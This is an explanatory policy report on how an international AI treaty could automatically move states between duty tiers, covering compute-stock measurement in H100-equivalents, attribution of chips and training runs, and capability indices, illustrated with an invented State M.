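# Automatic Graduation Between AI Capability Tiers in an International Treaty

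## What graduation between treaty tiers is and where the idea stands

An international treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) could sort its parties into tiers, or classes of states with the same treaty duties, and place heavier duties on states with more advanced AI. Because countries develop, such a treaty also needs a way to move them between tiers. Graduation is a state's move to a tier with heavier duties, and reverse graduation is the move back to a tier with lighter ones. Graduation is automatic when an indicator, such as the state's total AI computing power, passes a threshold that the parties agreed on beforehand, and the new duties follow without a further political decision. No AI treaty in force has such tiers.

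### Why duties might differ

The main argument for unequal duties is that the danger comes from a few identifiable sources. The United States and China build most of the world's most capable general-purpose models, although the risks are global, as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues observe in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). It makes sense to send inspectors to a site that could train such a model. In a country that owns a few hundred AI chips, they would find almost nothing to inspect, and the country would still bear the cost of hosting them. A government that expects heavy paperwork and little influence also has reason to stay out, and the treaty loses much of its value if developers can move their chips to a country outside it.

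International law already ties some of a state's duties to its capabilities. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) gives the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, as a major example. The protocol follows the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", which holds every state accountable for climate change while allowing for differences in what each can do. It applied this principle through a list of industrialised countries, and only those countries took on binding emission targets.

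The UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024 has a much softer version of tiers. It asks governments to carry it out while "taking into account different national realities, capacities, and levels of development", as quoted in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Each government can interpret that phrase as it likes. Tiers would prevent governments from deciding their own obligations, which is their purpose and also a reason for states to resist them.

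### Computing power as the yardstick

A rule that moves states between tiers automatically requires a measurable quantity, and most AI treaty proposals use computing power. Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, using data, until the model performs well. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes, measured in FLOPs (floating-point operations), each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) gives two reasons why this measure is popular. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and compute comes from physical goods with a concentrated supply chain, so outsiders can detect and count them. The paper also repeats the standard caution that training compute is an "initial filter" for picking out models that deserve a closer look.

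The calculations count AI chips, which are processors designed mainly for training and running AI models. Chips differ considerably in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, using Nvidia's H100 chip as the reference. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets one H100-equivalent at 989 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit number format. A chip half as fast counts as half an H100-equivalent.

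FLOP measure work done, like the kilometres a lorry has driven, and H100-equivalents measure capacity, like the size of a fleet. The Scher draft caps a training run at 10²⁴ FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros). At full speed, one H100 would need about 32 years to perform that many, sixteen would need two years, and a million would need 17 minutes. Real runs are slower because chips do not work at full speed throughout, and Scher and colleagues assume half speed when they estimate costs. A count of H100-equivalents also does not show how the chips are being used, since the same hardware can train a new model, answer users' questions or stand idle.

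A state's compute stock is the total AI computing power that the treaty attributes to it at a given time. For scale, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the power draw of 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 megawatts and cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide.

### Negotiated, voted and automatic reclassification

A treaty can move a state between tiers in three ways. Under negotiated reclassification, the parties amend the treaty or conclude a new one, and the state concerned agrees to its own heavier duties. Under voted reclassification, a body created by the treaty votes on the change. Under automatic reclassification, the parties fix the criterion in advance, and a state that meets it changes tier. This removes the political choice at the moment of change, though measuring whether a state meets the criterion still takes plenty of human judgement.

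The Scher draft illustrates how voting can cause deadlock. An Executive Council governs the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. The council's proactive decisions need consensus, and each member can veto decisions by the treaty's technical body. The draft has no tiers of states, but if it did and assigned them by the same procedure, either of these two leading AI powers could block its own graduation. Evidently to avoid delay, the draft lets the head of the technical body change compute thresholds at once where inaction would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

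Speed is probably the best argument for an automatic rule. The United Nations takes years to review whether a country should leave its list of least developed countries, a step it also calls graduation. A state's position in AI can change within months. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) reports that the fastest completed build of a frontier data centre took about four months and that the fastest planned build at gigawatt scale would take 12, and puts American models only about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If a conference met once a year and then waited for national parliaments to approve its decisions, its classifications would be out of date by the time they took effect.

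Governments can also plan around a numerical threshold more easily than around a committee's decisions. A government that can see it is approaching the threshold has time to pass laws and warn its companies, and it can check that a rival in the same position gets the same treatment. Scher and colleagues similarly think numerical caps prevent disputes over the meaning of vaguer language. Their example is the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

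If each graduation needs its own deal, the candidate can ask for something in return, and other parties can bring up grievances about trade or territory. Under an automatic rule, states that can project their own growth would still bargain over where to set the threshold, but they would do most of it once, before the treaty starts.

But such rules are blunt. Finke, who studies conditions for relaxing a limit on AI training, finds that conditions that are easier to verify are generally less accurate, because progress in safety research or in a society's resilience is hard to determine unambiguously. The same trade-off seems to apply to conditions that tighten duties. A state with many chips might use them only to run foreign models, while a state with fewer might have a laboratory whose better algorithms get more out of each chip. Finke also expects companies with money at stake to try to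 satisfy a condition regardless of its intent. With graduation, the incentive would be to stay just below the threshold, for instance by placing chips in another country.

Automatic rules also take away the parties' discretion. A formula makes no allowance for a war, or for chips that a state has bought but cannot yet power. Finke suggests that signatories would rank accuracy as the most important quality of a condition, followed by preservation of sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. That ranking counts against a bare formula, whose great strength is that everyone can check it. Finke recommends giving a new organisation a fixed period to specify the conditions, with withdrawal possible in extraordinary circumstances. The ranking is a qualitative judgement that depends on assumptions about how much governments fear AI and how close the leading states are to one another, so a designer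 need not accept it. Still, it suggests that a formula will be easiest to defend where mistakes are simple to correct, and hardest where a single reading would halt a country's training runs.

### Where things stand

The Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention is an AI treaty that binds the states that ratify it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes its obligations as principles that parties give effect to in domestic law, and each party can choose how to treat the private sector. Nothing in the convention depends on how much computing power a party has. The AI summits that began at Bletchley in 2023 have produced declarations and voluntary commitments. More than eighty states and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026.

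Researchers' proposals for stricter treaties contain thresholds, but these mostly classify training runs, chip clusters and models rather than states. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which set numerical limits. All four limit training runs, with prohibitions starting somewhere between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP, and three also limit chip clusters. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed an earlier set, in which some proposals had two or three steps. Above one level only a joint international laboratory could develop a model, and above a higher one nobody could. Because these tiers apply to models, a country faces the same rules whether it hosts one giant training run or fifty.

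The Scher draft comes closest to treating states differently. Its limits on training and on clusters are the same for every party, but it names the United States and China to the council, requires written approval from inspectors of both countries before any training run above a monitoring threshold, and funds the regular budget from council members' contributions. These special powers, and the burden of funding, are assigned to countries by name. If a third state overtook both in computing power, its position would not change until the existing members admitted it.

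Some plans would sort states by how well they regulate AI, regardless of how much compute they have. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would distinguish states by their compliance with safeguards. The paper also discusses an earlier plan by Robert Trager and colleagues for an International AI Organisation that would certify jurisdictions.

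Outside treaty design, researchers already sort countries by published criteria. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades them from Tier S down to Tier D on their participation in international AI governance, with explicit conditions for each grade. Schwab and colleagues use a test much closer to capability. They classify a country by whether any developer headquartered there had, by outside estimates, trained a frontier model by 30 July 2026. They use the definition in California's Senate Bill 53, which sets the threshold at more than 10²⁶ operations. Their boundary cases, France (home of Mistral AI) and Canada (home of Cohere), fall below it. Neither classification imposes any duties, so governments have had little reason to contest them.

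*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* is the closest thing to a policy recommendation for capability tiers. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published it in November 2025. A large group led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge wrote it. The paper recommends dividing responsibilities according to each country's development level, technological capacity and governance foundation, with the leading developers responsible for risk assessment and governance of frontier models. It argues that developing countries bear heavy compliance burdens but have hardly any influence on decisions, and cites a UN finding that 118 of the 193 member states took part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives. Its precedents are the climate principle behind the Kyoto Protocol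 and the special treatment of developing countries at the World Trade Organization.

The report states the principle but gives no indicator, threshold or procedure for moving a country from one level of responsibility to another. Its three criteria could also conflict, since a rich country with strong regulators and few chips would rank high on two and low on the one that matters most for frontier risk.

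The best-known attempt to put countries into AI tiers was unilateral and relied on a list of named countries. In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, issued the AI Diffusion Rule to regulate the spread of the most advanced models and large chip clusters. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* summarises the rule as exempting 18 allies from its restrictions, capping chip exports to about 120 countries, and cutting off adversaries including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), a copy of the regulation, names the favoured destinations, which do not include Poland or Portugal, although both are NATO members. It also provides a higher allocation for countries that give assurances to the US government, so a country could improve its position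 only through a deal with Washington.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it. In the announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security objected to the burden on companies and to the harm to relations with dozens of countries from "downgrading them to second-tier status". The episode is weak evidence about tiers in general, because a new administration was discarding its predecessor's policy. The rule also rationed what countries could buy, so being in the top group was a privilege, whereas being in the top tier of a safety treaty would be a burden. Still, the complaint about status deserves attention. A country in the middle group had no published number that explained its place or that it could reach to change it.

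### State M, an invented example

Suppose a treaty has three tiers. Tier 1 requires yearly declarations. Tier 2 requires registered chip clusters and outside testing of models. Tier 3 requires on-site inspection and limits on training, and it applies once a country's compute stock reaches 1 million H100-equivalents. No actual proposal contains these numbers.

State M is in Tier 2. It has 400,000 H100-equivalents and doubles its stock every nine months, so after *t* months it will have 400,000 × 2^(*t*/9). To reach the Tier 3 threshold, its stock must grow by a factor of 2.5, which takes 9 × log₂(2.5) months, or about 12.

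| Months from now | State M's compute stock (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 400,000 |
| 6 | 635,000 |
| 9 | 800,000 |
| 12 | 1,008,000 |
| 18 | 1,600,000 |
| 21 | 2,016,000 |
| 30 | 4,032,000 |

Under an automatic rule, State M graduates at about month 12. If a treaty body instead needed nine months from that point to gather evidence and vote, State M would have about 2 million H100-equivalents by the time of the vote, twice the level at which the parties had wanted inspectors on site. If graduation required an amendment that took eighteen months, State M would have about 4 million.

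The smooth curve makes the automatic route look simpler than it would be. On Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, 1 million H100-equivalents draw about a gigawatt, so State M needs about 600 megawatts of new supply within the year, and its stock will grow in jumps as data centres open. Some of the chips on its soil may belong to foreign companies, and some of its own companies' chips may be abroad. State M's total in month 12 could be 900,000 or 1.1 million, depending entirely on which country each of these chips is counted under.

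## Measuring a state's computing power and its largest training run

State M's total is hard to determine because it depends on which country each chip counts under and on how the treaty converts different chips into H100-equivalents.

### Converting chips to H100-equivalents

Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that produces many of the public estimates of AI computing power, converts chips to H100-equivalents by comparing the peak number of 8-bit operations they can perform per second. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

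"8-bit" refers to how much memory each number takes up. Chips process shorter, less precise numbers faster, and an H100 is about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. The Scher draft defines its unit by 16-bit speed. The 8-bit and 16-bit definitions give the same answer for any chip that also doubles its speed at 8 bits. The count becomes uncertain when a maker has published no 8-bit figure, as with Huawei's Ascend 910C. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) assumes that this chip doubles its speed too, which makes the roughly 600,000 units from 2025 equivalent to about 460,000 H100s. Dividing the chip's 16-bit speed by the H100's 8-bit speed would give only about 240,000. The difference, which arises only because the 8-bit figure is missing, is more than half of State M's stock.

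Training depends heavily on arithmetic speed, while answering users' questions (inference) often depends on how quickly a chip can fetch data from its memory. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with about 15% of the arithmetic power of its H200 but a great deal of memory bandwidth. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought nearly 1.5 million H20s, equivalent to only about 224,000 H100s in arithmetic power, but considers the H20 arguably better than an H100 for inference. Inference capacity is also growing faster than arithmetic power. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* bases that figure on the capacity to run AI agents and reports that 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6×.

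H100-equivalents also don't account for networking. Fifty thousand chips count the same whether fast links let them train one large model together or they are scattered over forty ordinary data centres, where doing so would be difficult. The unit still seems a sensible default for a treaty mainly about training. Parties that worry more about very large numbers of AI agents at work would need something closer to the inference index that Epoch introduced in November 2026, which adds memory and communication between chips.

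The size of a state's stock also depends on when a chip is counted. Epoch's estimates mostly follow vendors' revenue, and vendors record a sale when the hardware reaches their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. Installation can take weeks or months more. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that new global computing capacity is doubling every nine months, the same pace as State M's stock. At that pace, a three-month lag between delivery and installation makes the delivered total 26% larger than the working total.

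Some chips sit unused for much longer. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to mainland China. An H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so these unused chips exceed State M's entire stock. The treaty should probably count stored chips, because otherwise a state could stay under the threshold by keeping chips in storage.

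Electricity use provides only a rough check on estimates of a state's computing power. According to Epoch AI, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 700,000 H100-equivalents on 1.1 gigawatts, or 1.6 kilowatts each. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 at 1.7 million H100-equivalents on 1.9 gigawatts, or 1.1 kilowatts each. An inspector who knew only that a state's data centres drew a gigawatt could therefore infer anything from about 640,000 to 920,000 H100-equivalents.

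### Territory, ownership or use

A treaty could measure a state's computing power by the chips on its territory, the chips its companies own, or the chips its companies and agencies use, including those they rent through the cloud.

An advantage of counting chips by territory is that each chip is in one place, which an inspector can visit. In October 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate that combines customs records with data on domestic production. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share is still rising and reached 78% of new computing power in the first half of 2026. An older territorial estimate, for large chip clusters in May 2025, puts the American share at about three-quarters, and Epoch AI puts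 China's share of those clusters at 15%.

Customs records were not designed to measure a state's computing power. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that American imports under the code for graphics processors fall far below what Nvidia's production would imply, plausibly because the chips often cross the border inside servers. Countries may also classify the same product differently. Even a perfect count of the chips in a country would not show who benefits from them, because *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that customers can use many AI supercomputers remotely.

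Counting computing power by owner gives different results. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, while five American companies owned over 70%. Google alone had around 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total.

Most chips owned by Chinese companies are probably in China, so the switch from territory to ownership is unlikely to explain why China's share halves. The ownership data stop earlier and leave out smuggled chips, which would make up roughly a third of China's total on Epoch's median estimate. Adding the smuggled chips would close most of the gap. The unit also has a large effect. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the same ownership database but measures in gigawatts, which puts China's share at around 11% because China relies on chips that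 deliver less computing per watt. By number of chips, the customs-based share is about 18%.

Attribution matters more where foreign companies do much of the business. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) maps the positions that countries hold in the AI supply chain, from materials to finished services. It links Switzerland to nine positions through companies headquartered there, but to only one through activity on Swiss territory. Vietnam has one position through its companies and four through activity on its territory. A country that hosts foreign data centres would show the same kind of split, although these figures do not count chips. According to the report, neither a company's headquarters nor activity on a country's territory establishes government control by itself.

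Ownership is also easy to rearrange. A technology company may own a data centre jointly with the developer or outside investors through a special-purpose company. Epoch handles such cases informally, which is fine for research, but a treaty would need legal tests of ownership. Companies would then restructure to suit those tests.

Counting chips by who uses them comes closest to measuring what the parties care about. OpenAI owns very little of the hardware behind its models, yet by Epoch's median estimate it used more computing power at the end of 2025 than any other developer. Because OpenAI rents mostly from American companies, counting its chips by user instead of owner would hardly change the American total. The same method could greatly increase China's total, because American rules generally permit Chinese customers to rent chips in data centres outside China. *How much US compute is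 China renting from the cloud?*, a blog post from May 2026, estimates that Chinese companies could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents from American providers. The providers do not publish the true figure and may not track it.

| What the count covers | China's share of the world total |
|---|---|
| AI chips in China, by number | about 18% |
| AI chips in China, by computing power | about 10% |
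| Large clusters in China, by computing power (May 2025) | 15% |
| Chips that Chinese companies own, by computing power (end of 2025) | just over 5% |
| Chips that Chinese companies own, by electrical power | about 11% |
| Chips that Chinese companies own or rent from American clouds, by computing power | about 9% to 50% |

The last row adds the rental estimates to the ownership figure, assuming a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents. The resulting range is too wide to support an automatic rule.

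For a country nearer the threshold, such as State M, the choice of measure can change its tier. In month 12, State M has 1,008,000 H100-equivalents on its soil. Suppose foreign companies own 250,000 of these and State M's companies own another 140,000 abroad. Its total by ownership is then 898,000. If foreign customers use 200,000 of the H100-equivalents on its soil and its own developers use 290,000 elsewhere, its total by use is 1,098,000. State M is therefore in Tier 3 by territory and by use, but in Tier 2 by ownership.

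At State M's rate of growth, all three totals pass the million mark within three months of one another. A factor-of-two difference, like the one between the Chinese figures, would put the dates nine months apart. Fast growth therefore makes moderate measurement errors more tolerable than they first appear, at least while the growth continues.

Counting chips by territory seems the best default, because on-site inspection needs the host government's cooperation whoever owns the machines, and the count does not depend on cloud providers' customer records. Its main weakness is that State M's companies could build their next data centre across the border. A treaty could respond by counting each chip towards both the host and the owner's home state, which would give State M a total of 1,148,000. Double counting does no harm if the threshold is a fixed number, but it would distort a threshold set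 as a share of the world total. It would also raise the totals of host countries that have little say over how foreign companies use the chips.

### The states nearest the threshold

The United States and China would be in the top tier under almost any of these counts. The rule would instead move countries like the Gulf states, Malaysia, Japan and France between tiers, and the public data on them are much weaker.

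World figures suggest that at most three countries besides the United States and China could have had a million H100-equivalents each at the end of 2025, and quite possibly none did. If the United States has received 72% of AI computing power and China about 10%, everyone else shares about 18%. Epoch AI puts the world total at around 20 million H100-equivalents, so that share is about 3.6 million. This estimate is rough because the shares and totals cover slightly different periods, and the stock has grown quickly since then.

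In Epoch's cluster data from May 2025, Japan and France play a marginal role despite their long history in supercomputing. In its ownership data, Epoch groups Japanese, French and Gulf companies into a large "Other" category that it does not fully break down. Most Gulf figures are announcements of planned sites, such as 5 gigawatts in the United Arab Emirates and 3.5 gigawatts across three projects in Saudi Arabia, rather than measures of existing computing power.

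Lists of large sites are of limited help. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that Epoch's July 2026 list of more than 60 large data centres, some still under construction, corresponds to about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27% of deployed computing power. Most of the world's capacity is evidently outside the listed sites, and a mid-sized holder could have much of its capacity in smaller buildings.

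Malaysia's computing power is particularly hard to measure because servers pass through the country. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Subtracting Malaysia's recorded exports from its imports would therefore count $3.2 billion of servers that had left the country as still there. An H100 costs more than $20,000, so the error could be as large as about 160,000 H100s. Malaysia could then graduate partly because of chips that are in China.

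A treaty would need each party to declare its data centres and chips before the rule took effect, since these public estimates could serve only as a check on those declarations.

### Estimating the size of a training run

Compute stock measures what a state could do. The alternative is to look at the largest training run that its developers have carried out. An outsider can estimate a run's size from the hardware:

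training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Suppose a company in State M trains a model on 50,000 H100s for 100 days, at 40% utilisation. An H100 has a 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and 100 days is 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds, so the run comes to

50,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × (8.64 × 10⁶) × 0.4 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

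Utilisation is the hardest of these numbers to know from outside. At 30% the result would be 1.3 × 10²⁶, and at 50% it would be 2.1 × 10²⁶.

The other method estimates compute from the model's size and the amount of training data. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and its data come in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations to make a prediction and about four more to work out the adjustment. Total compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. If State M's company reports a trillion parameters and 28 trillion tokens, the estimate is 6 × 10¹² × 2.8 × 10¹³, or again about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models the formula should include only the parameters used per token. Counting all the parameters could overstate the run's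 compute several times over.

A treaty should call for both calculations. They rely on different records, so a developer who wanted to understate a run would have to falsify both its hardware logs and its account of the model, and make the two agree.

Outsiders now have little information about the size of training runs. The largest run Epoch knows of is that of Grok 4, xAI's mid-2025 model, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend has continued, someone has trained a considerably larger model since Grok 4. The most likely reason Grok 4 still holds the record is that developers no longer publish enough to estimate their models' training compute, though growth in training runs may also have slowed.

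### What a training figure misses

The formula based on parameters and tokens covers pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model with reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and the attempts that score well are reinforced. Much of the computation in this second stage goes into generating the attempts, and a count of pretraining tokens includes none of it. Hardware logs capture it, provided the treaty defines a run as everything from the start of pretraining until the developer stops changing the model. Without that definition, a company could move work from one stage to the other and report a smaller run.

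A wider definition would still leave out the research behind the model. Epoch estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. A state could host thousands of experiments that shaped a frontier model without hosting a large training run.

The size of a state's largest training run also leaves out the computation done when a model is used. A model can often do better on a hard problem if it reasons for longer or makes several attempts, so a developer can improve performance without more training. The state's stock of chips reflects this to some extent, since the extra reasoning needs chips.

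Copying is probably the most awkward problem. A developer can obtain some of a large model's abilities for a small fraction of the compute by training a small model on its outputs, or it can download a model whose parameters are public and train it further. If State M's company spends 10²⁴ FLOP improving a foreign model that took 10²⁶ to train, its own contribution is about 1% of the total. Counting only that contribution would greatly understate State M's capability, but counting the inherited compute as well would let any university department with a downloaded model move its country up a tier. Tests of the model itself handle this case better than any count of FLOP. They would also capture efficiency gains that let developers reach the same ability with less compute.

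### Which state a run belongs to

Suppose the company that trained the model has its headquarters in one state, its data centre in State M and most of its researchers in a third. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* divides a multinational model's training compute equally among the countries associated with it, so that its compute counts only once in the world total.

Dividing a training run equally among the countries involved is reasonable for a chart of national shares but would work badly as a treaty rule. A run of 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP split among three states would count as 5.7 × 10²⁵ for each, so none would cross a threshold of 10²⁶. Companies would soon start adding countries to their projects to stay below the threshold.

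Because the indicator is a state's largest run rather than a sum, the same run can count in full for more than one state. It makes sense to attribute a run both to the state where the developer has its headquarters, which can give the company orders, and to the state that hosts the computation, which can send inspectors or cut the power. Staff location is a poor basis for attribution because researchers can work remotely and change countries within weeks.

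The treaty also needs a rule for training runs spread across data centres in several countries. It could, for example, attribute the whole run to every state that supplied more than a tenth of the computation. This would prevent developers from avoiding the threshold by splitting a run into smaller pieces, without attributing the run to a country that hosted only a minor part.

A host state might graduate because of one foreign customer. If an American company rents a data centre in State M for 100 days, State M's own engineers may learn almost nothing about frontier training. That hardly matters for inspection duties, since the machines are there and could do the same again, but it matters a good deal for duties to test models or regulate developers, because State M may have no developer to regulate. A treaty that puts all these duties in one tier will assign some host states the wrong duties.

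### Potential against performance

A state's compute stock includes many chips that are not used for frontier AI. By Epoch's median estimates, the five leading American developers together used about 6 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, out of a world total of around 20 million. Google DeepMind used about 1.6 million, a third of what Google owned. The rest served cloud customers and other Google products, including advertising. The developers also used much of their share to serve users, which took about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025. A state with large data centres for advertising and foreign cloud customers could therefore have a large compute stock but no frontier developer.

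The opposite error is more dangerous. A state can have well under a million H100-equivalents and still be able to train a model on the scale of the largest known run. State M's run of 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP used 50,000 H100s, an eighth of the state's current stock, when State M was far below the Tier 3 threshold. If it could connect all 400,000 of its H100-equivalents and keep them at 40% utilisation, it could match Grok 4's training compute in about 37 days.

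A threshold on training runs would catch this only after a developer has finished a run and reported it. By then the model exists, and someone may already have copied it. The developer also controls the timing and most of the evidence, and can stop just short of the limit. Accumulating chips takes money, buildings and electricity, and outsiders can see much of this before the state does anything dangerous with the chips.

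A state's stock of chips is the better main indicator if the rule is meant to have inspectors in place before a large training run begins, even though the stock includes many chips with harmless uses. The largest training run is more useful for catching a state that has used a modest stock for an ambitious run. It is also better evidence when a state with many chips claims not to develop frontier models, though the absence of a reported run proves little unless inspectors can see the logs.

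## Measuring how capable a state's AI models are

Chips and FLOP are inputs, but the parties to a treaty mostly worry about what a finished model can do. A treaty could measure this directly with a composite score from many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks), the length of the tasks a model can complete, or its results on tests of dangerous abilities such as cyberattack. It could also measure how many months a state's best model is behind the frontier (the performance of the most capable AI models at the time).

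### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is a poor basis for a treaty because, as Epoch AI observes, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which the best models all score near the top and can't be ranked. Epoch AI therefore combines 41 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Not every model has been tested on every benchmark, but there is enough overlap to estimate the difficulty of every benchmark and the ability of every model together. This makes it possible to compare models that were tested on different benchmarks.

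For each benchmark, the method fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve of this form:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s* × (*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *s* is how steeply scores rise. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.2, the expected score is about 12% for a model with a capability of 140, 50% for one at 150, 88% for one at 160 and 98% for one at 170. The benchmark separates the two strongest models much less clearly than it separates the weaker ones.

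Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. The scale has no maximum, and its zero point is arbitrary. It is linear, so a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score.

The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Before that it rose by about 6 points a year. These were the best scores for three countries in the data that Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026:

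| Country | Best model | Released | ECI (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) |
| China | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 157.3 (154.7–159.7) |
| France | Mistral Medium 3.5 (Mistral AI) | April 2026 | 142.5 (139.7–145.3) |

The frontier has probably moved since. Epoch's trend line reaches about 169 in early December 2026, with a 90% range of 165 to 175.

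The same data have little coverage of the countries that a graduation rule would move between tiers. They include no model from Canada's Cohere, and their newest model from the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates dates from May 2024.

Scores also change after publication, because Epoch AI recalculates all of them together whenever new results come in. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 in data published around May 2026 and 154.6 in September. That two-point difference equals about seven weeks of progress at the frontier. Unless the treaty froze a version of the index for each measurement, a state could cross the threshold because of new test results for someone else's model.

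### Is compute only a proxy?

If training compute closely predicted capability, a treaty could set its tiers by FLOP instead of by tests. Epoch AI lists both training compute and index scores for some models, which allows a rough check of how closely the two are related.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
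| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 149.7 |

The error ranges overlap, so it is safest to treat the three models as about equally capable. Their training compute differs by a factor of more than 50, and a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would cover only Grok 4. Epoch labels the compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative, but only a very large error could account for their gap with DeepSeek. Nine months of improvements in methods explain part of the difference, and distillation, the practice of training on a stronger model's outputs, may explain another part.

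The proxy argument is right about training runs. It is weaker against a state's compute stock, which can be measured before a model exists, while capability scores and training figures are available only afterward.

### The length of task a model can complete

A time horizon is easier for a minister to understand than an index score of 160. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long a human expert needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the model is expected to succeed half the time.

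METR has more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task, fits a curve of the model's success rate against human time, and takes the human time at which the curve crosses 50% as the model's horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. This refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long GPT-5 can work alone, and models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people. Nor does it mean that GPT-5 can do half of all two-hour office jobs, because METR's tasks are tidy and self-contained, and METR found that AI agents did worse on messier ones.

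Parties could sensibly debate whether a model that can do a week's programming calls for inspectors, but METR's time horizon measure can't currently identify such a model reliably. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When Epoch launched its index, a gain of about five points corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a model 14 points above GPT-5 would reach the 16-hour limit, and the most capable models were close to that level by the summer of 2026.

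METR also does not promise to test every important model. After Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it added only American models through May 2026, so its figures can't show how capable China's models are today, let alone State M's.

### Tests of dangerous abilities

If the parties mainly fear one kind of harm, they could test directly for the ability to cause it. Tests for cyberattack ability are the best developed. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, rates models on a scale where 400 more points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. A model that solves a task 10% of the time (odds of 1 to 9) would solve it about 53% of the time (odds of 10 to 9) if it rated 400 points higher.

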